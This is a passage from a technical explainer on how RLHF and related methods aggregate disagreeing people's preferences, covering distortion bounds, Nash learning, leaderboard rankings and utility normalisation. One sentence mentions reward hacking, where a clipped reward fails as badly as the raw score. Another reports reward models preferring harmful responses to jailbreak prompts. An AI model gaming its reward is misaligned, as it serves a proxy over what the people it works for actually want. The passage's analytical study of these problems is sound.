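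Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the labellers, no method can always learn the ranking by average utility. Their result holds for any continuous preference model, given at least two outputs and two types of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for people who choose without errors. Procaccia and colleagues proved one for the Bradley–Terry model, showing that the fitted scores can be arbitrarily far from the average utilities. Halpern and colleagues mention that a straight-line link function would be an exception, because averaging win rates would then amount to averaging utilities.

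These theorems assume that average utility is the right target, which requires everyone's utility to be in the same unit. Here, each person's utility is still measured relative to the noise in their own comparisons, so the 30% who "lose 4" may just be surer of their judgement.

### Counting correct pairs

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which works with anonymous labels if the disagreement is symmetric. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of the labels for which the chosen output has the higher score, however small or large the gap between the two scores.

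The method assumes that any departure from average utility is as likely among people as its exact opposite. Let t be the first output's average utility minus the second's. If t is zero, this symmetry implies that exactly half of choices go each way. Raising t makes everyone more likely to choose the first output, so a majority chooses it exactly when its average utility is higher. Scores that agree with the majority on every pair therefore rank the outputs by average utility, and these scores predict the most labels correctly.

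The accuracy and caveats example meets this condition because the two halves differ from the average by equal and opposite amounts. Given enough data, the sign estimator would put the average value of caveats at zero. Standard economic models with Gaussian variation in tastes also meet the condition.

The 70–30 population does not. Its average is −0.5, with 70% of people 1.5 above it and 30% 3.5 below. Most labels favour the option, so the sign estimator gives it a positive score, as the ordinary fit does. The method therefore can't protect a minority with a lot at stake, though it does correct a distortion that arises when one set of weights has to fit many pairs.

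To test it, the researchers used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each simulated person, generated labels from these weights, and treated the average of the weights as the truth.

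| | Ordinary fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between fitted and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ordered differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with disagreement increased twelvefold | 18% | 11% |

The researchers did not make the disagreement symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. However, the simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and their utilities followed the same kind of model that the estimators used. An angle of 41° is still a large error. For utilities that aren't weighted sums of known features, the guarantee covers only how outputs are ranked, but a KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the differences in utility between them.

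Siththaranjan and colleagues handle anonymous labels differently, by modeling the disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each output a distribution of possible scores. One version works like Thurstone's model with Gaussian errors, except that each output has its own variance.

They tried this on Anthropic data in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving one. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on 4%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. They also fitted a range of scores for each response to the combined labels and judged the response by the lowest 1% of its range. This reduced the preference for harmful responses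 to 13% of jailbreaks, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This rule is deliberately cautious and doesn't estimate average utility.

### Majority labels

Some developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes the voting rule. Each pair now has a single winner, so an output's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats, which is known as the Copeland rule. An output that beats every rival, called a Condorcet winner, then always comes first. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so the fit ranks blue first. Blue never loses, so the developer needs a penalty to keep its fitted utility finite.

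Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF has the same property because most pairs have only one label, and that this helps explain why it works well. But a single label records one person's choice, which may differ from the majority's. If a random person from the colour example labels each pair, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and red wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The fit ranks first whichever colour wins both of its comparisons in the dataset, so in this example it ranks red first more often than blue.

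Majority labels also remove the little information that win rates contain about strength of preference. The option that 51.7% of labels favour then wins every time, and the labels of the students who need Pell Grants disappear.

Sometimes no output beats all the others. If one third of people rank three outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The log-odds of these three preferences add up to 3 × log 2, or 2.08, but the differences between scores around the cycle must add up to 0. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score. Nash learning, which trains a policy on pairwise win rates without fitting a score, can handle such cycles.

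In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's fitting error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to tell outputs apart, and the other from preferences that no single score can match. Richer features reduce the first but can increase the second by exposing more cycles in the preferences. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

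A model with more features can always reproduce the scores of a model with fewer, so the split doesn't show that adding features makes the best possible fit worse. In the three-output cycle, a model that can't tell A from C gives each output a 50% chance of winning in every pair, and so does a model that can tell all three apart. Their total error is the same, but the split labels it differently. Where more features increased the total error in the experiments, it was probably because they were hard to fit.

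### When the fit overrules everyone

If every output has its own free score, the fit never ranks one output below another that everyone likes less, because the Borda score doesn't. Real reward models lack free scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and test them against two standard requirements from voting theory:

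- Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one output to another, the fit ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent that ranking, the fit returns it.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both, as can any fit that minimises a convex loss of the usual kind.

The proof uses three outputs with two features each. A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). Each has a near-copy that is lower on the first feature by, say, 0.01, and C's copy is also 0.005 higher on the second. Suppose that 60% of people give the features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. Both groups value C's copy 0.01 more than C, so everyone prefers the copy.

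The groups disagree on most of the other pairs. The 60% prefer A to B and B to C, and the 40% prefer the reverse. The fit to these pairs gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of almost zero. C's copy has less of the first feature, so it scores below C. The unanimous preference is too small a part of the total loss to change the weights. The fit also doesn't recover the ranking that 60% of people share, even though the model could represent it.

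In this construction the reversed outputs are nearly identical, so the mistake would make little difference to people. The theorem also covers only fixed features, but developers usually train the features too. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the failure to richer models. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they don't estimate how often such reversals happen.

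Fitting a utility to majority labels solves only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that this achieves pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only which output the majority prefers, because it cannot distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

They propose a rule that meets both requirements. It allows only rankings that the model can represent and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the outputs that come first in at least one of these rankings, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote, then fills each later place in the same way. Applying the rule requires every unanimous preference and the majority's choice on every pair, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't provide. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry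 loss can also satisfy both requirements.

### Linking labels to the people who gave them

Knowing which labels came from the same person can distinguish populations that look identical when the labels are anonymous. Suppose each person judges the take-it-or-leave-it option twice. If everyone gains 0.07 from it, the two judgements agree 50% of the time. If 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 4, the judgements agree 71% of the time, because the people who lose 4 almost always say no.

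Shirali and colleagues use such links to correct DPO. From pairs of labels by the same person, they estimate how much the utility gap between two outputs varies across people, and then use the approximation

win rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. In the 70–30 population, the average gap is −0.5 and the variance is 5.25, so the formula gives 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%. Ordinary DPO leaves out the variance term. An average gap of −0.5 would then imply a win rate of 37.8%, so DPO takes a rate above 50% as evidence that the average is positive. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured compromise outputs, while the corrected version favoured the outputs with the highest average utility.

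The correction is only approximate. The average utility gap between A and B can be recovered exactly if one person of each type judges every pair and the types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choosing B equal e raised to the sum of their utility gaps, where each gap is A's utility minus B's. The average gap is the logarithm of those odds divided by the number of types. However, this method uses only unanimous judgements, which can be rare. If seven of ten judges gain 1 from A relative to B and the other three lose 4, all ten agree about once in 10,000 tries.

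Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the policy directly on the labels. With more than three types, any such loss that yields the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

The researchers tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with anonymous labels, and DPO policies agreed on 71.7%, up from 67.4%. But they redrew the three types' judgements of each pair until all three matched, so every training label required at least three judgements and often more. Fitting a separate utility for each type and averaging the results would also use the disagreements, though it would require training and storing several reward models.

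## How much average welfare the fit can lose

We can't always tell from anonymous comparisons which output has the highest average utility, but the output that a method picks may still be nearly as good. A method's loss factor for one population of users is the highest average utility that any available policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. A loss factor of 1 means that no available policy does better, and 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is its largest loss factor over all possible populations.

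### From elections to noisy comparisons

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to study elections, where voters rank the candidates without revealing how strong their preferences are. Suppose 51% of voters give A a utility of 0.01 and B a utility of 0, while the other 49% give A 0 and B 1. A wins the vote with an average utility of 0.0051, although B's average is 0.49, so the loss factor is 96. If the majority's preference were weaker, the loss factor would be larger. Theorists usually exclude such cases by putting all voters on a common scale. Even then, the distortion of every voting rule grows with the number of candidates, and Borda's rule has infinite distortion.

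In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied the idea to RLHF. In their model, each person gives every output a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between outputs according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Everyone has the same choice sharpness β, which is the log-odds of choosing an output with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

People's errors make the problem much easier. When β is 5, the 51% who barely care choose A only 51.2% of the time, while the 49% who care a lot choose B 99.3% of the time. A now wins only 26% of the comparisons, so a method that follows the win rate picks B.

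The main results assume that an unlimited number of people each make one comparison, all on the same prompt, and that the fitted model can score each output independently of the others. These assumptions remove errors from small datasets and from generalising across prompts, leaving only the loss due to disagreement among people.

Loss factors depend on where each person's zero is, which comparisons don't reveal. Consider the option that 70% of people gain 1 from and 30% lose 4 from, and divide the utilities by 4 to fit the scale. Suppose the 70% have a utility of 0 without the option and 0.25 with it, and the 30% have 1 without it and 0 with it. Average utility is then 0.3 without the option and 0.175 with it. RLHF chooses the option, so its loss factor is 1.71. If the 70% instead have 0.75 without the option and 1 with it, nobody's choices change, but the loss factor falls to 1.18. The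 theorems' bounds hold for every placement of the zeros within the scale. They rely on β being the same for everyone, because otherwise a person who chooses more consistently might not care more.

### Straight lines around the choice curve

Average win rates don't determine average utilities because the logistic curve isn't straight. But the curve lies between straight lines, which Gölz and colleagues use to bound how much average welfare the fit can lose.

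Suppose a person gives A a utility of u and B a utility of v. If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of β/4:

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)(u − v)

If u is below v, the curve lies below the straight line from its value at −β to its value at 0. That line rises by σ(β) − ½ over one unit of utility, so

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (σ(β) − ½)(u − v)

The slope of the tangent is at least as large as the slope of the other line. Since utilities are never negative, a single inequality covers both cases:

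σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v

With a β of 5, the right-hand side is 1.25u − 0.493v. It is linear in both utilities, so we can average it over any population:

A's win rate over B − ½ ≤ 1.25 × average utility of A − 0.493 × average utility of B

If A wins at least half of the time, the left-hand side is at least 0. B's average utility is then at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times A's. For any β, the factor is

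(β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, this is close to β/2. It approaches 1 as β approaches 0, because the curve is nearly straight when people choose almost at random. When β is small, though, the method needs many more comparisons to measure the win rates.

### A population that hides the best option

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller loss factor when each person makes only one comparison. Their proof uses a population in which a minority cares intensely about one output. With a β of 5, the utilities might be:

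| | Special output | Every other output |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 80.1% of people | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The minority chooses the special output over another output 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 37.8% of the time. Together they choose it exactly half of the time. The other outputs also tie with one another, so in every comparison, the two outputs are equally likely to be chosen.

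The labels would look the same whichever output was the special one. With many outputs, a method therefore has almost no chance of finding the special output in every version of the problem. When it picks another output, the loss factor is 2.48. If we keep lowering the majority's 0.1 and adjust the size of the minority to keep the win rates at one half, the loss factor approaches 2.53. With only ten outputs, a random pick would limit the loss factor to about 2.2.

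This argument no longer covers every method when people make several comparisons each, because a method could look for patterns within each person's choices. It still covers RLHF, which ignores who gave which label. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to every method that, when one output loses to all the others, gives that output no more than an equal share of the probability. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to identify which types of people make up the population. A method could then optimise average utility directly.

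### How much more RLHF can lose

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the output with the highest Borda score, which depends on win rates against a pool of rivals. The straight-line bound doesn't directly compare that output with the best one, so the proof has to use it twice.

For a β of 5, write U(pick), U(best) and U(rivals) for the average utilities of RLHF's pick, the best output and a random rival. The pick wins at least half of its comparisons, so U(rivals) is at most 2.53 × U(pick). The pick's Borda score is also at least as high as the best output's. Applying the upper line to the pick and the corresponding lower line to the best output gives

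0.493 × U(best) ≤ 1.25 × U(pick) + 0.757 × U(rivals)

Replacing U(rivals) with its limit shows that U(best) is at most 6.42 times U(pick), which is the square of 2.53. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF's loss can really reach the square, but they prove that it can exceed the minimum for every β:

| β | Chance of choosing the worst possible output over the best | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | RLHF's distortion is at least | RLHF's distortion is at most |
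|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion in this model because it fits the same scores.

A variation on their example shows how RLHF can pick the wrong output even when another wins every direct contest. The β is again 5, and B makes up 99% of the rivals:

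| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% of people | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.7% of people | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Win rate against B | 50.02% | – | 50.04% |

People choose C over B slightly more often than they choose A over B, so C has the highest Borda score and RLHF picks it. But A's average utility is 3.4 times as high, and people choose A over C 50.8% of the time. The example depends on differences so small that reliably detecting C's advantage against B would take more than 200 million comparisons per output. With less data, RLHF would pick among the three more or less at random and lose less utility on average.

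Whether these losses are worrying depends on β. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people choose the worst possible output over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the lowest distortion is 2.34. They consider that distortion quite reasonable for a worst case. But people could also make that choice 1% of the time because they click at random in 2% of comparisons, and β could then be much larger.

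### A KL limit can make the loss exponential

A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy stops RLHF from simply moving to the highest-scoring output. Gölz and colleagues use a hard limit instead of the usual penalty, and prove that the two formulations produce the same policies. They measure the loss in average welfare against the best policy within the limit.

In their example, the best output is out of reach, and the policy has to choose between two outputs that the comparisons barely distinguish. Here is a version of it with a β of 5:

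| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and almost never produces C, but almost every comparison is against C. A KL limit of 1 lets the trained policy choose freely between A and B, but not move noticeably towards C.

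The 97% prefer A to B, but they like C so much that they almost never choose either over it. The logistic curve is nearly flat at such low win rates, so A's extra utility of 0.2 adds only about 1 percentage point to its win rate against C. The 3% choose B over C almost every time, which adds more than that to B's win rate. The fit therefore scores B above A, and training moves the policy to B. The loss factor is 6.5, already slightly above the limit of 6.42 for RLHF without a KL limit.

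As β grows, the majority's preference for A becomes harder to see in comparisons with C, so a smaller minority can put B first. In the proof, this minority shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−β). At β = 10, it is about one person in 2,200, and the loss factor is 220.

Enough direct comparisons of A with B would prevent this, since people choose A 71% of the time, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much. No single set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fit depends mostly on the pairs that appear most often.

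The loss can be even greater when developers don't draw the two outputs in a pair independently. For every positive β, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's loss factor has no upper limit.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback uses win rates instead of fitted scores. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy, which produces an output. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's output minus the share who prefer the other player's. Training looks for a policy that no other available policy beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Despite the shared name, the method is unrelated to Nash bargaining.

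For a single prompt without a KL limit, Nash learning is equivalent to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If one output beats every other, the rule always picks it. In the example where RLHF picks C because of its record against B, Nash learning picks A.

If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery is a mixture. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. The lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Against an opponent that always plays A, the lottery picks B half the time and loses by 20 percentage points, and picks C a sixth of the time and wins by 60, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin is also zero against B and against C.

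Both players have the same options, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half of the time against any policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. By the straight-line inequality, that policy's average utility is at most 2.53 times the equilibrium policy's when β is 5, which is the optimal bound. The bound for RLHF uses the inequality twice because RLHF compares outputs through a pool of rivals, whereas Nash learning compares its policy with the best one directly.

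The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any KL limit, and any mix of pairs in the data, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate its win rate. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee is relative to policies no further from the reference policy than the trained one. In the exponential-loss case, Nash learning would use the 71% win rate of A over B and choose A.

For text, the win rates have to come from a trained preference model, and the theorem doesn't cover that model's errors. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that Nash learning also has to solve a min-max problem, in which the policy is trained against an opponent that is also improving, while RLHF solves a simpler minimisation. The same work reports that people or a stand-in judge preferred a Nash-trained model to an RLHF-trained one in 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation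 task. This is evidence that the method can work, but Nash learning optimises win rates, and a higher win rate doesn't guarantee higher average utility.

Randomised outputs are another drawback. In the cycle above, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance, and a majority would have preferred some other answer to whichever one a user gets. Randomness is less strange in a language model than in an election, since a policy normally samples its outputs anyway. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the original proposal for Nash learning counted more diverse outputs as an advantage.

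When there is no cycle, Nash learning without a KL limit can be as one-sided as RLHF. It always picks an output that beats every rival 51% of the time, so it also chooses the option that gives 70% of people a gain of 1 and 30% a loss of 4. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an output don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

### How much depends on where the comparisons come from

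In the case with the exponential loss, the outputs in the comparisons have little in common with those of the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers confine the fitted scores to a fixed range before training. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

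B measures the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. It is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL strengths, the distortion of RLHF grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is tight, so some populations cause losses of about that size. When the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is optimal up to that constant.

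The three-output case shows why matching helps. If the comparisons came from the reference policy, nearly all of them would be between A and B, and the fit would rank A first.

It also shows that the mismatch has to be extreme. The fit puts C about 3.3 above B, but B only 0.12 above A, so replacing A with C raises the fitted utility far more than replacing A with B. For the trained policy to produce B about 95% of the time, the reference policy would have to give C a probability of roughly 10^(−38). If it instead gives C a probability of one in a million, with the KL limit still 1, the trained policy produces C about 9% of the time, and the loss factor falls from 6.5 to 1.3, even without clipping.

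*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss in its lay summary as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But for long texts, B may be large even when two models seem similar. If one model gives each of 300 word pieces a 10% higher probability than another, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole text is about 29. Many such differences are probably harmless, because they concern the wording and not anything people care about, but they still count toward a bound based on the largest ratio.

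The clipping assumption matters too. Fu and colleagues list clipping among the common remedies for reward hacking, but in their main experiment a clipped reward failed as badly as the raw score. Many systems also don't use clipping.

The two papers are compatible because the first rules out a good guarantee for RLHF that holds for every source of comparisons, while the second proves one for the case where the source matches the reference policy and the rewards are clipped. In both, some loss is unavoidable and grows with β. A guarantee that is optimal "up to a constant" still leaves room for Nash learning to have a better one, since the earlier lower bound for RLHF is about twice as high when β is large.

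Developers are close to the favourable case when they collect new comparisons of the reference policy's own outputs, but may be far from it if they reuse public comparisons or another team's reward model, as the Rufus-Air team did.

### What this means for model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. It fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is the same fit as in RLHF without a KL limit, with models in place of outputs. A model's average utility here is its average value to a random user with a random prompt.

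The example of the population with the hidden best option also applies to model leaderboards. Suppose only one model solves a kind of problem that 20% of users bring, but it is slightly worse than the others for everybody else. With a β of 5, it can tie with the others on the leaderboard while being worth about 2.5 times as much to the average user. A ranking by win rate can also put a worse model first. In the worst case, some other model is at least 3.48 times as useful as the winner. That ratio never exceeds 6.42 if the site draws the two models in each pair independently.

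Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so it doesn't draw pairs that way. For some ways of choosing pairs, the loss has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule, which counts how many other models each model beats, would be more reliable, but they don't test either on real leaderboard data.

### Losses measured on ratings

Worst-case bounds don't show how much welfare a typical population loses. The populations in the proofs have carefully balanced groups, and most of their members are almost indifferent. To measure a loss factor, researchers need people's utilities as well as their comparisons, and preference datasets rarely include even a proxy for utilities.

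Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings in two studies. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the other, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen kinds of people. The researchers treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, generated one error-free comparison per person, and trained policies on the comparisons alone. A KL limit of 0.5 kept the policies close to choosing uniformly at random.

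They calculated a separate loss factor for each of several overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts, relative to the best fixed policy for that group. The table shows the average loss factor of the worst-off group:

| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Uniform random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

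When choices are error-free, β is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, but the losses were modest. They hardly changed when the researchers added errors with a β of 4, where Nash learning's figures were 1.27 and 1.32.

For the coffees, the worst-off group did better under a random choice than under Nash learning. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. The guarantee covers only the population's average, so it doesn't protect every group.

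The policy in the middle row, which Brodkey and colleagues propose, uses information about the user to reduce the loss. Suppose two equally common types of people want opposite answers, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. Any policy that ignores type averages 0.5, but a policy that is given each user's type can average 1. The researchers prove that their method gives every chosen group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, their loss shrinks to zero as the data grow. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the method does not improve the worst case.

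In these experiments, the researchers used a handful of fixed options and trained no language model. They also assumed that a given rating stands for the same utility whoever gives it, and they measured Nash learning rather than RLHF. The closest evidence on RLHF is the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, in which the ordinary fit put 12% of pairs in the wrong order by average utility. Such mistakes do little harm if they mostly involve outputs of nearly equal value, but a lot if they involve the few outputs that matter most to someone.

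## Adding utilities fitted separately

A developer who knows who gave each label doesn't have to pool the labels. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) estimates a separate reward function for each person and then combines the functions, most simply by adding them. Developers can do the same with groups of users, or with objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

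Fitting each person's utilities separately keeps the strong preferences that pooling compresses. But if choice sharpness (β) differs between people, the sum of the fitted utilities can be highest for the wrong option, even with unlimited data.

### Steady choices look like strong preferences

Suppose two people choose between replies P and Q, and we somehow know their true utilities in a common unit. Person 1 prefers P by 1. Person 2 prefers Q by 0.5, but chooses much more consistently:

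| | True utility gap | β | Chooses the preferred reply | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | P by 1 | 1 | 73% | P by 1 |
| Person 2 | Q by 0.5 | 4 | 88% | Q by 2 |
| Sum | P by 0.5 | – | – | Q by 1 |

The gap between two fitted scores is β times the gap in utility, so adding the fitted scores counts person 2's utility four times. Q therefore gets the higher sum, although P has the higher total utility.

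A pooled fit has nearly the opposite fault. Aouad and colleagues showed that it discounts people who are nearly certain of their choices. The next table compares the average of the two separate fits with a single fit to an equal mix of both people's labels. The true average favours P by 0.25 in every row.

| Person 2's β | Average of separate fits | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P by 0.25 | P by 0.22 |
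| 4 | Q by 0.50 | Q by 0.30 |
| 40 | Q by 9.50 | Q by 0.55 |

As person 2 becomes more consistent, the pooled gap levels off at 0.55, while the average of the separately fitted gaps grows without limit. If person 2 never chose P, their fitted gap would be infinite and they would decide the outcome alone.

These errors may not cancel out, even in a large population, because people's consistency can be related to what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the most consistent annotators gave significantly higher harm ratings than the least consistent. Using only the most consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts. If the same people are more consistent in pairwise comparisons too, adding everyone's fitted scores would shift the total towards stricter judgements of harm. That may be desirable if the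 less consistent annotators are making mistakes, but not if they have different values.

### What Harsanyi's theorem supplies

Measuring everyone's utility with gambles would remove β, but the utilities being added would still have no common unit, as in the example of Ana and Ben, who wanted replies of different lengths. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that giving everyone the same rating scale doesn't make their utilities comparable, because some people may use more of the scale than others. The paper suggests that machine translation might be an exception, since showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation could fix both ends of the scale.

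The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a social ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version with three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of gambles, and the social ranking, satisfy expected utility theory.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the social ranking agrees. If someone also strictly prefers it, the social ranking strictly prefers it too.
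- For each person, there is a pair of gambles between which everyone else is indifferent and that person isn't.

Then, whichever von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities we use to represent these rankings, there are unique positive weights w and a constant c such that

social utility = w₁ × utility of person 1 + w₂ × utility of person 2 + … + c

The theorem doesn't determine which social ranking is right. In the example with P and Q, equal weights favour P, while giving person 2 three times the weight of person 1 favours Q by 1.5 to 1. Both rankings can meet all three conditions. The weights also depend on the units of each person's utilities. If we multiply person 2's utilities by four, we must divide person 2's weight by four to keep the same social ranking.

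Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as a measure of welfare. The theorem supports a weighted sum of individual utilities, but equal weights require a further argument, especially when each person's scores are multiplied by an unknown β.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark question whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism. An increasing but nonlinear transformation of expected utility ranks every gamble in the same order. If such a transformation is the true measure of a person's welfare, the social ranking no longer follows a weighted sum of welfare. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantitative meaning independent of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This would help justify adding those utilities, but the weights would still have to come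 from elsewhere. Adding RLHF scores also requires assuming that people's error rates reflect their attitudes to risk.

### Equal ranges

One way to get a common unit is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This cancels β, because β multiplies the range of a person's scores by the same factor as every gap between them. If P and Q are the only options, rescaling also removes all information about how strongly each person prefers one to the other, so adding the scores just counts votes.

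The method needs more options to be informative. Suppose there is a third reply, R:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's utility | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of fitted scores | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum after rescaling to 0–1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Rescaling gives the right answer here because the utility gap between the best and worst replies is the same for both people. If person 2's gap were three times as large, Q would have the higher total utility, but P would still have the higher total rescaled score.

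Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens derive it in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Karni and Weymark instead add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. This condition requires the social ranking to treat two gambles as equally good when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a person's preference by how much switching to the preferred gamble is worth to that person, in added probability of getting their best outcome instead of their worst.

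Karni and Weymark present this way of comparing people as a moral judgement. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if that isn't true. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration."

### How an extreme option changes the result

Adding a reply X that person 1 finds horrible (utility −4) and person 2 values at 0 widens person 1's range from 1 to 5, so their preference for P over Q shrinks to 0.2 after rescaling. Person 2's preference for Q is still 0.5, so Q now wins by 0.3, even though neither person has changed their mind about P or Q and nobody wants X.

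This can easily happen in RLHF, because the worst output in a sample may be gibberish or dangerous advice. It is also hard to avoid in principle. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation arguing that if we infer the strength of people's preferences from those preferences alone, we have to use their comparisons with other options. The result can then depend on which other options are used.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, argues for giving everyone's utilities the same variance instead. It compares several ways of giving people, or moral theories, an "equal say", and finds equal variance the best supported under two definitions of "equal say". It also quotes Sen's objection that equal ranges are no fairer than other symmetrical rules, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making the utilities of all the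 options add up to 1.

The table shows the lead under each method. Under equal variances, the unit is one standard deviation.

| Available replies | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | P by 0.50 | P by 0.90 |
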